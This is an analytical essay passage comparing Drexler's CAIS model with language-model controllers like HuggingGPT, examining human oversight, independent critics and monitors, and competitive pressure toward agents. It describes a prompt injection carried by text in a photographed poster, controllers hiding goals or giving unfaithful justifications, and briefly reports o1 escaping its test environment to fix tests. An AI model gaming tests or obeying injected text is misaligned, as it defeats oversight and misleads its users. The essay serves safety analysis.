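A larger gap opens when no existing model can do the task. Drexler pictures services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. When a task falls between tiles, a second layer of services can produce a model for it, for example by adapting a training method that worked on similar tasks. For the first user, this requires data and computing power and causes a delay. He imagines a slower, more expensive layer behind that one, where AI research systems can search for new architectures and training algorithms. He expected these high-level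 development services to work "by delegating tasks and coordinating other, narrower services".

HuggingGPT has no equivalent of the second layer. Estimating a speaker's age from a recording isn't on its list of task types, so if a user asks for that, the program may pass the message to ChatGPT as chat. In Drexler's account, some service would gather recordings from speakers of known age, train a model on them and add it to the collection, so the next person to ask would get a quick answer.

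A collection of services that can't extend itself isn't comprehensive in Drexler's sense. ViperGPT comes closer, since Codex writes a new program for each question, but that program only combines existing functions, and ViperGPT doesn't keep it as a service for the next user. Under Pesl's proposal, a language model would write integration code that could be kept and reused.

General models have also made it less worthwhile to build a service on demand. Suppose that training an age estimator costs $100 and each use costs 1 cent, while a general model does the job acceptably for 2 cents. The new model saves 1 cent per use, so it pays for itself only after 10,000 uses:

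100 / (0.02 − 0.01) = 10,000

The general model is cheaper for a rare request. Drexler's second layer makes most sense for tasks that are common or that general models do badly.

### Who keeps the authority to decide?

Drexler expected people to hand over some decisions to machines and keep others. People are too slow for missile defence or rapid financial trading, so competition pushes them to let machines decide. But strategic decisions usually leave time to think, and mistakes are more serious. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for senior people to choose from. He argued that they would gain little by giving up that choice, and that even a hurried leader could scan a short list.

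In HuggingGPT, ChatGPT writes one plan and the program runs it without offering the user alternatives. The user first learns what happened from the reply. By Drexler's own standard, the choices made along the way look like tactical decisions because they are very small, although leaving the user out of them appears to conflict with what he expected. The user still decides what to ask for, and nobody loses authority when a program picks a captioning model. A person who had to approve every such choice would lose the benefit of the system.

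The software could also allow more human control. Developers can have the released code return a plan without carrying it out, so an application could show the plan to a person first. To produce Drexler's menu, developers would have to ask ChatGPT for several plans, with the estimated cost and risk of each.

A controller with a very broad goal is a harder case, because whoever divides the goal into parts may be making most of the important strategic decisions.

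### The dispute over who divides a task

Readers of the report disagreed about this point. In the comments on the summary of Drexler's report, Wei Dai, who has written several posts on AI safety, asked what would stop someone from building a general agent by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. The pair could be given internet access so that it could call other services as needed. His example was a request for a plan to cure cancer.

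Apart from the scale of the goal, this is a fair description of HuggingGPT, four years early.

Peter McCluskey, who also reviewed the report, answered that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software. McCluskey took the chapters on strategic decisions and biomedical research to mean that humans should break such a goal into narrower tasks. On that reading, HuggingGPT's planning stage does a task Drexler reserved for people.

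McCluskey changed his mind after rereading the report. He now thought senior decision-makers would have a service that could do some strategic planning, even for dangerously broad goals, and would probably restrict access to it. He suspected that Drexler had been deliberately vague about the safeguards. Shah took the more permissive view throughout, and counted a plan maker as a service like any other.

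The text supports McCluskey's second reading better than his first. In the biomedical chapter, Drexler wrote that AI could automate "a full range of technical and managerial tasks", and managing a research project surely includes dividing up the work. He also expected high-level development services to delegate. McCluskey's main quotation for the first reading comes from the same chapter, where Drexler doubts that developers would ever treat all of cancer research as one task for a generic system to learn. That sentence is about how developers train AI systems, so it leaves open whether a person or a program splits up a request later.

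Drexler may not have thought the question needed much attention, because the work in his examples is mostly divided already. He lists laboratory techniques, experiments, biological modelling, resource allocation, project management, clinical practice and regulation as separate activities with separate experts. AI services would take over tasks within this structure, so nobody would have to divide "cure cancer" from scratch. Law and institutional rules would still require human oversight of clinical work and experiments on living subjects. HuggingGPT's users bring requests that have not already been divided into tasks, so ChatGPT has to divide each one itself.

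Drexler seems to have allowed software to divide tasks and wanted people to choose among strategies, but he didn't specify where one ends and the other begins. Shah added that Drexler probably wouldn't call Dai's combination an AGI agent anyway, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal, and what it did would depend on the request. Both reasons also apply to HuggingGPT.

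### Drexler's view in 2023

Drexler reviewed the report chapter by chapter in a LessWrong post in July 2023, after HuggingGPT had appeared. He judged that, overall, the abstract model fitted the facts quite well, although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

Drexler acknowledged his main mistake. He had pictured specialised systems supplying specialised services, but a single technology turned out to supply translation, summaries, conversation, medical answers and code. He argued that this did less damage to his account than it seemed to, because developers can turn a general model into a specialist with a prompt or some further training, or as he put it, "generality facilitates specialization". In Chameleon, for example, seven of the 13 modules are OpenAI language models with different prompts.

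He also softened two of his arguments against general agents. One was that such an agent would have to combine an implausible range of functions in a single system. Language models had shown how this could happen, and he conceded that this weakened the argument significantly, though not decisively. The other was that general agents would offer no compelling value. He still thought that services reduced the value of general agents, but he now considered such agents easier to achieve than he had believed, and likely to be developed.

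Looking back, Drexler was more positive about the chapter on coordination. He wrote that language models put many abilities in one system, but that in practice developers were linking them into toolchains with a variety of other models. He had more reservations about the chapter on matching, which had assumed a rather flat arrangement where any task can go to any service at any time. He now thought that stable patterns of delegation were closer to current practice. That counts slightly against HuggingGPT as the pattern for future systems, because it makes a new arrangement for every request.

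Near the end of the report, Drexler predicted that the most versatile services would interpret what people want and coordinate other models. These services would work like general agents serving their users, but with an architecture that people could more easily direct and monitor. This is the closest he comes to describing a controller. He doesn't mention HuggingGPT, Visual ChatGPT or any similar system. The nearest work he cites is FrugalGPT, a method for using language models at lower cost.

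He also skipped chapters 26 to 37 because he considered them either outside his focus or too broad to summarise. These include the chapters on design services, strategic decisions and biomedical research, so the retrospective doesn't settle the dispute over who divides tasks.

Drexler's verdict of "quite well" deserves some caution, because he is judging his own forecast and an abstract model fits events more easily than a specific one. If a general model with a prompt counts as a specialised service, almost any AI product fits. The parts where he says he was wrong are more informative.

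### Has anyone else made the comparison?

Hardly anyone seems to have said whether HuggingGPT is an example of CAIS. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* page, which collects the forum's posts on the subject, lists 24 from 2019 to January 2026. Ten date from May 2023 or later, but no title names HuggingGPT or a similar controller. The posts may mention one in passing. The closest title is *They gave LLMs access to physics simulators*, from October 2022, which shows that somebody connected tool use with Drexler's model before ChatGPT existed.

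The public argument has been about general models instead. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett still agreed with much of the report but thought it had neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. He had taken the report to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, though he allowed that Drexler might not have intended this.

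In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one reader argued that the field could have produced services that people combine like tools, but had instead produced three big laboratories with three big models. The reader added that every copy of GPT-4 had the same memories and nearly the same values, which made the copies more like one entity than a market of services. Barnett agreed that GPT-4 was not very modular, but said it did not pursue long-term goals or plot with its other copies. He called it "just a bounded service", which he said was what Drexler had been talking about.

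The reader said that it would count in Drexler's favour if different companies held millions of different adapted versions of the largest models. Hugging Face's millions of public models resemble the predicted variety, but few of those that Wu, Yang and colleagues analysed in 2026 had more than one like. The trained controllers send most of their work to a handful of general models.

The people who built controllers described them in different terms from Drexler's. Shen and colleagues call HuggingGPT an agent. In *OpenAGI*, Ge, Hua and colleagues similarly aim to have language models draw on expert models to solve complex tasks. They write of "comprehensive AI Agents" and present the work as a step towards AGI. Drexler had used "comprehensive" for a collection of services, which he offered as an alternative to the single general agent.

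## Do the safety advantages claimed for AI services carry over?

The safety advantages Drexler claims for AI services carry over fairly well to the specialist models but poorly to the controller. Engineers can test an object detector on its own, limit its inputs and keep it unchanged. But in HuggingGPT, one general model writes the plan, usually picks the specialists and reports the result, and no other system reviews its work.

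Drexler compared services with a hypothetical AGI agent that modifies itself and pursues its own goals. HuggingGPT is clearly safer than such an agent, since ChatGPT's weights don't change while it runs and its job ends when it replies. It is less clear that HuggingGPT has the features that Drexler expected to make services safe.

### Tested parts that stay the same

Drexler argued that developers can test the components of a structured system separately, test the system as a whole, and reuse the components that work well. A good test result is also easier to trust for a standalone component, such as an object detector, which has no reason to deceive its testers. If the component were part of an agent with its own goals, the agent might have such a reason.

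Specialist models do have the advantage that each can be tested before a controller uses it. Smirnova and colleagues tested all 26 of their models before CAMO chose among them. HuggingGPT makes little use of this advantage, because it shortlists models by number of downloads instead of test results.

Testing the whole system is much harder than testing each model separately. Suppose a plan has four subtasks and the controller can choose among five models for each. An engineer could test the 20 models, but the controller could combine them in 5⁴ = 625 ways for this plan alone. The combinations matter because a model can work well on normal inputs and fail on another model's output. For example, a captioning model that does well on photographs might be useless if an earlier failure leaves it with a stick figure to describe, which can happen with HuggingGPT's released code.

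Developers can keep a tested model stable by storing their own copy. But HuggingGPT's shortlist depends on current download counts and on which models are running, so the same request could go to a different detector next week. Developers who rely on commercial models have even less control, since another company decides when to change or withdraw them.

### Limits on information

Drexler listed several ways to constrain an AI system without understanding its internal workings. Developers can restrict what information it receives, how much its network can store, and what it retains between tasks.

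HuggingGPT applies the first of these limits to its specialists. In the example of the girl reading a book, the speech model receives a caption but not the picture or the conversation. Ordinary software enforces this limit, so it holds however the speech model behaves.

ChatGPT, by contrast, receives the conversation, the plan and all the results. In 2023 it didn't receive the photographs themselves, but only because it couldn't process them. A controller that can handle images, as SciOrch's can, doesn't have this limit. The concern is that a single model gathers almost everything about a request and also decides where to send it. Broad knowledge alone doesn't conflict with Drexler's model, since he wanted translation systems to know a great deal.

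Removing ToolOrchestra's web tool also protects confidential files better than stating a preference for local search, because a limit enforced in software is more reliable than a preference learned in training.

### Competing proposals and independent checks

Engineers of complex systems often compare several designs, send them out for review, and ask one team to attack what another has built. Drexler expected AI services to check one another's work in the same ways. These checks work only if the reviewers are independent, and he thought varied services would be. Some writers, by contrast, had argued that advanced AGI agents would share so much knowledge and so many objectives that they would be effectively equivalent.

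HuggingGPT produces one plan and has no reviewer. Asking for a second plan with the same prompt would rarely help, because Shen and colleagues set ChatGPT's temperature to 0, which makes it give nearly the same answer each time. Socratic Models, a simpler system from 2022, came closer to Drexler's idea because GPT-3 wrote 20 captions and a separate image-text model chose among them.

A made-up example shows why independence matters. Suppose a controller gets 20% of its plans wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones. If the reviewer is equally good at catching every kind of mistake, 4% of all plans are wrong and get through:

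0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

Now suppose that the reviewer is another copy of the controller. It shares the misunderstanding behind half of the wrong plans and misses all of those, but still catches 80% of the rest:

0.10 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.12

Three times as many wrong plans get through, although the reviewer is as good as before on the mistakes it doesn't share.

Specialist models can provide some independent evidence. When HuggingGPT's classifier reported a tiger and its captioning model described a zebra, the disagreement was a useful warning. But ChatGPT, the controller, settled the disagreement itself and then reported a confidence figure that none of the models had returned. A separate program could have caught the unsupported figure by searching the models' results for it.

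### The open agency model

In 2023, Drexler proposed organising AI systems so that planning, criticism and action stay separate. He called such a system an open agency and contrasted it with a single opaque agent that does everything.

The process starts when someone states a goal, perhaps with a budget and other limits. Generative models, such as language models, propose several different plans. Other systems compare and criticise these plans to help people choose. Agents with narrow tasks then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget. Independent monitors evaluate the results so the plan can change if something goes wrong.

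Drexler mentions travel planning as an everyday use. If Ana were planning a trip to Lisbon on a €500 budget, one model might propose an evening flight and a hotel, and another might propose a train. A critic could flag that the airline's €50 baggage fee puts the first plan €10 over budget. Ana would choose a plan, and a booking program with a €500 spending limit would make the reservations. A monitor would then compare the confirmations with the plan she approved.

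HuggingGPT has only some of these roles:

| Role in an open agency | In HuggingGPT |
|---|---|
| Generative models propose different plans | ChatGPT proposes one |
| Independent critics evaluate the plans | none, though the program checks that it can read the plan |
| People choose a plan | none |
| Agents with narrow tasks carry it out | specialist models |
| Independent monitors evaluate the results and prompt revisions | none |

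Drexler stressed that an open agency is an arrangement of roles, and that large, highly capable models could in principle fill all of them. HuggingGPT's use of a general model is therefore not the main problem, and a developer could add the missing roles without replacing ChatGPT. The critics would provide a better check if they came from a different company or had different training, for the reason given in the example above.

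Some later controllers have parts of this arrangement. SAGE's controller does its own monitoring by comparing each result with the user's request. Ma and colleagues added a program, independent of the language model, that checks whether a plan's tools exist and fit together. The program can't determine whether the plan is a good idea.

Adding roles increases the number of model calls. HuggingGPT uses one call for planning, but if three models each wrote a plan and two critics reviewed each plan, it would need nine calls before running a specialist. That makes little sense for a request to caption a photograph. Drexler wrote that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks such as driving or playing a board game. He recommended open agencies for work such as building a factory or developing a drug, where people already divide responsibilities.

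### How much does a readable plan help?

Drexler described agents based on language models as "opaque, unitary, and perhaps not the best point of departure" for safe AI. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take a much more favourable view in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Their definition of existential catastrophe includes people permanently losing control to AI.

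The paper defines a language agent as a language model connected to files that hold its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. The paper's main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where GPT-3.5 directs the characters. One character, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day persuading people to vote for him. A researcher can find that goal by reading his file.

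Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design reduces three problems. One is that a numerical reward may encourage the wrong behaviour. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the system learned to turn the red brick over instead. They could have given a language agent the instruction in English.

Another problem is that a system can learn the wrong goal even from a sensible reward. For example, a system trained to open chests also learned to collect keys for their own sake. A language model can infer that spare keys are useless once every chest is open. The last problem is that neural networks are hard to interpret. The philosophers argue that written goals and plans would let people, or another AI system, detect a dangerous plan and stop it, though they don't claim to make the network readable.

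They illustrate the possible effect on risk with an earlier estimate by Joe Carlsmith. It multiplies the probabilities that safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, that some systems then seek power, that they permanently disempower humanity, and that this is an existential catastrophe:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third numbers by ten and halve the second, which gives about 0.05%. With smaller reductions they get 1.9%. The second estimate is nearly 40 times the first, and both come from their own judgement, not from measurements of language agents, so the calculation shows what their argument would imply if it were right but isn't evidence for the argument.

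HuggingGPT's readable plan has some safety benefit because the program runs only the subtasks listed there, so ChatGPT can't call a specialist that the plan doesn't show. A single network that turns a photograph directly into a spoken answer produces no such list. But the plan doesn't show whether ChatGPT has interpreted the request correctly or which results it will leave out of its reply.

ChatGPT's stated reason for choosing a model is less informative than the plan, because the program would act on the choice whatever the reason. Smirnova and colleagues' controller justified choosing a larger object detector with a performance claim that was not in the description.

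Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a similar objection, based on a finding that a hint in a prompt could lead GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to a wrong answer, which the models then justified without mentioning the hint. They reply that a language agent wouldn't receive such prompts, and that GPT-4 didn't make the mistake when they tried similar ones. The first reply doesn't work for a controller that uses a model hub, because the models' publishers write part of its prompt. Faghih and colleagues showed in 2025 that a boastful description can strongly affect a controller's choice.

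Another worry is that the language model might have hidden goals and write plans that serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it. This fits HuggingGPT well, since each call depends on a prompt that a developer can inspect. They also answer that the language model lacks the information that its outputs direct an agent. This second answer doesn't fit HuggingGPT, because Shen and colleagues wrote prompts that describe an AI assistant dividing a request into tasks and selecting models to process it, and ChatGPT receives this description every time.

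The argument is even weaker for trained controllers. Training moves some of the delegation policy into weights that nobody can read as rules, and it brings back the numerical rewards that language agents were supposed to avoid. For example, ToolOrchestra's formula can reward a controller more for making unnecessary calls to a preferred tool, which is a mild version of the Lego problem.

Better control over an AI system can also help someone who wants to misuse it. The philosopher Yum raised this objection to language agents. Kirk-Giannini shared many of Yum's concerns but replied that the original claim was about people losing control, not about deliberate misuse. In Drexler's report, too, protection against losing control does not amount to protection against misuse. Drexler warns that advanced services could empower bad actors, and the plans a user chooses among may be harmful even if they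 have been well reviewed.

### Will competition remove the safeguards?

Even if developers can add human choice and independent review, they may not keep them. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only give advice will lose to systems that act.

He is responding to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who used Google Maps as a model for safe AI. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best, and the driver decides what to do. Karnofsky called this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would work out the best action and then carry it out.

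Gwern's economic argument is that people are slow. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time that a process takes, then even infinitely fast machines can speed it up by a factor of at most

1 / *h*

If a trader takes up half of the time needed for each decision, speeding up the rest can at most double the speed of decisions. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments where people played with computer help, they at first improved the computers' play, but from around 2007 human errors, including misclicks, decided many games.

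HuggingGPT fits this prediction. Its released code can return a plan without running it, but it normally runs the plan immediately. If the models took 20 seconds to run and the user spent another 20 reading the plan, waiting for approval would double the total time, perhaps for a single caption.

By the same formula, human approval adds proportionally little time to larger decisions. If managers spend two days choosing among plans for a factory that takes 200 days to build, skipping their review would save only 1% of the time. Competitive pressure to remove human approval is therefore strongest in fast, repetitive work and much weaker in the large projects for which Drexler proposed open agencies. There is also less pressure to remove automated critics, because they don't have to wait for a person.

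Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, and better whenever action helps. For example, it can look for missing data or decide how long to work on a problem. He adds that this requires the agent to have enough experience to learn when acting is useful.

Su and colleagues' results show how much that condition matters. GPT-5 did worse on Humanity's Last Exam when it could also call other language models, even though it could have ignored them. The small controller that the researchers trained to delegate did much better with the same models. This supports Gwern's view that reinforcement learning is the least bad way to learn to control something complex, including other AI systems.

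*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a book's companion website, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wanted that. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

These arguments weaken the case for Drexler's services less than the case for Karnofsky's tools, because Drexler accepted agents with bounded tasks. But they suggest that developers will be tempted to loosen those bounds. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), describes how this could happen in a company. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It might then connect its AI systems and tell them to maximise shareholder value, a goal with no natural end. According to Ngo, Drexler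 agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

### Could safe services add up to an unsafe agent?

Ngo summed up his objection to CAIS as a dilemma. Services become harder to make safe individually as they become more powerful, but less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo expected the difficulty to come mainly from an overseer, a service that combines the others to perform new tasks. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and might have to work for a very long time on complex plans. If it also had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services too, and expected that they would disagree about whether such an overseer could compete.

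A language-model controller oversees other models on a small scale. HuggingGPT divides this job into separate calls for planning, selection and reporting, each with its own instructions. That is a limited version of the answer Ngo expected from Drexler. ToolOrchestra's controller is closer to what worried Ngo, since its developers trained it to manage other models for up to 50 turns. But they rewarded it for finishing one task at a time, and Su and colleagues' results contain no evidence that it pursues anything beyond that task.

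Ngo also doubted that systems whose parts people understand could compete with systems trained as a whole. In CAIS, people should know what each service is for. Without that requirement, he wrote, each lobe of the human brain could count as a service. But developers often get better results by training a whole system together and letting its internal divisions form during training. He gave the example of the post he was writing, which drew on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he couldn't see how to divide among services.

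The evidence for Ngo's objection is mixed, as it was for Shah's similar one. Voice assistants support it, while ToolOrchestra, whose models exchange readable text, is a modest counterexample. Whether readable text loses too much information seems to depend on the task. Tone of voice is hard to convey in a transcript, but a model can write down the answer to a mathematics question with little loss.

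Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that advanced services would make such agents easier to build. He expected someone to build one unless others actively prevented it.

He also warned that connected services could develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He called for research on how to design stable and transparent systems, and for research on how agents behave so that designers would know what to avoid. People who deliberately build adaptive systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, would be an especially difficult problem.

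A developer could turn HuggingGPT into a crude version of such a system without changing any of its models. A short program could send each reply back as a new request, with an instruction to keep looking for ways to make money, so ChatGPT's job would no longer end with a reply. It would probably be ineffective, since captioning pictures and generating speech give it few ways to earn anything. The risk would be more serious if it had tools that could make payments or send messages.

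Drexler still thought that developers could manage unexpected behaviour more easily in a system of stable parts than in an agent that modifies itself. He expected them to notice which arrangements caused trouble and avoid them. That is reasonable when engineers design an arrangement once and use it many times. This approach gives less protection when a controller creates a new arrangement for each request, because the trouble may first appear while someone is using it. Models that are safe on their own can combine into an unsafe system, so approving every specialist isn't enough.

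### Faults that enter through the specialist models

A controller can also make a good plan and still get a bad result if one of the specialist models is faulty. HuggingGPT is exposed to this risk because its released code doesn't check whether anyone has reviewed a model.

Some faults are ordinary. Kadasi and colleagues found unexplained output labels in 2025. If a controller misinterpreted such labels from a sentiment model, it could reverse every answer even though the model was working correctly, and no error message would appear.

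Using PlanBench-XL, Liu and colleagues found in 2026 that newer language models still have trouble with such silent failures. But that test used simple lookup tools and didn't simulate an attacker, so it doesn't measure how well a controller would resist specialists that deliberately mislead it.

An accurate specialist can also pass on misleading content. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a poster that has an instruction to ignore earlier requests printed on it. A text-recognition model would correctly copy those words into the controller's prompt. In HuggingGPT, they could distort the final reply but couldn't start another subtask, because the plan is already finished. A step-by-step controller such as Visual ChatGPT receives each result before choosing its next call, so the words could influence that choice. Step-by-step control is more flexible because it can react to unexpected results,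 but this also gives misleading outputs more influence.

A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's forum post about language agents asked why there was so little discussion of attacks on the underlying language model. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had worried about such attacks in a related design, and his solutions had significant drawbacks.

One defence is to give each model a narrower role. *Role Architectures*, an essay on the open agency model, attributes much of language models' vulnerability to their use as public, general-purpose systems. It recommends specific roles with designated inputs and a restricted set of actions. An object detector already has such a role. The controller is harder to restrict because it has to accept almost any request, but developers can still divide its duties between models. For instance, they can use one model to read text from a user's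 photographs and another to make payments.

Developers can also treat a specialist's output as data to check. Software can reject an unknown label or a bounding box that lies outside the image. For important requests, it can compare results from two models trained differently. These checks catch impossible or inconsistent outputs but miss plausible errors that both models share.

The simplest protection against unreviewed models is a list of approved ones, with a stored copy of each tested version. The trusted records of past performance that Faghih and colleagues propose would help developers decide which models to approve. Such a list would reduce the openness that Shen and colleagues saw as a strength of HuggingGPT, because the controller could not use a new model until someone had reviewed it.
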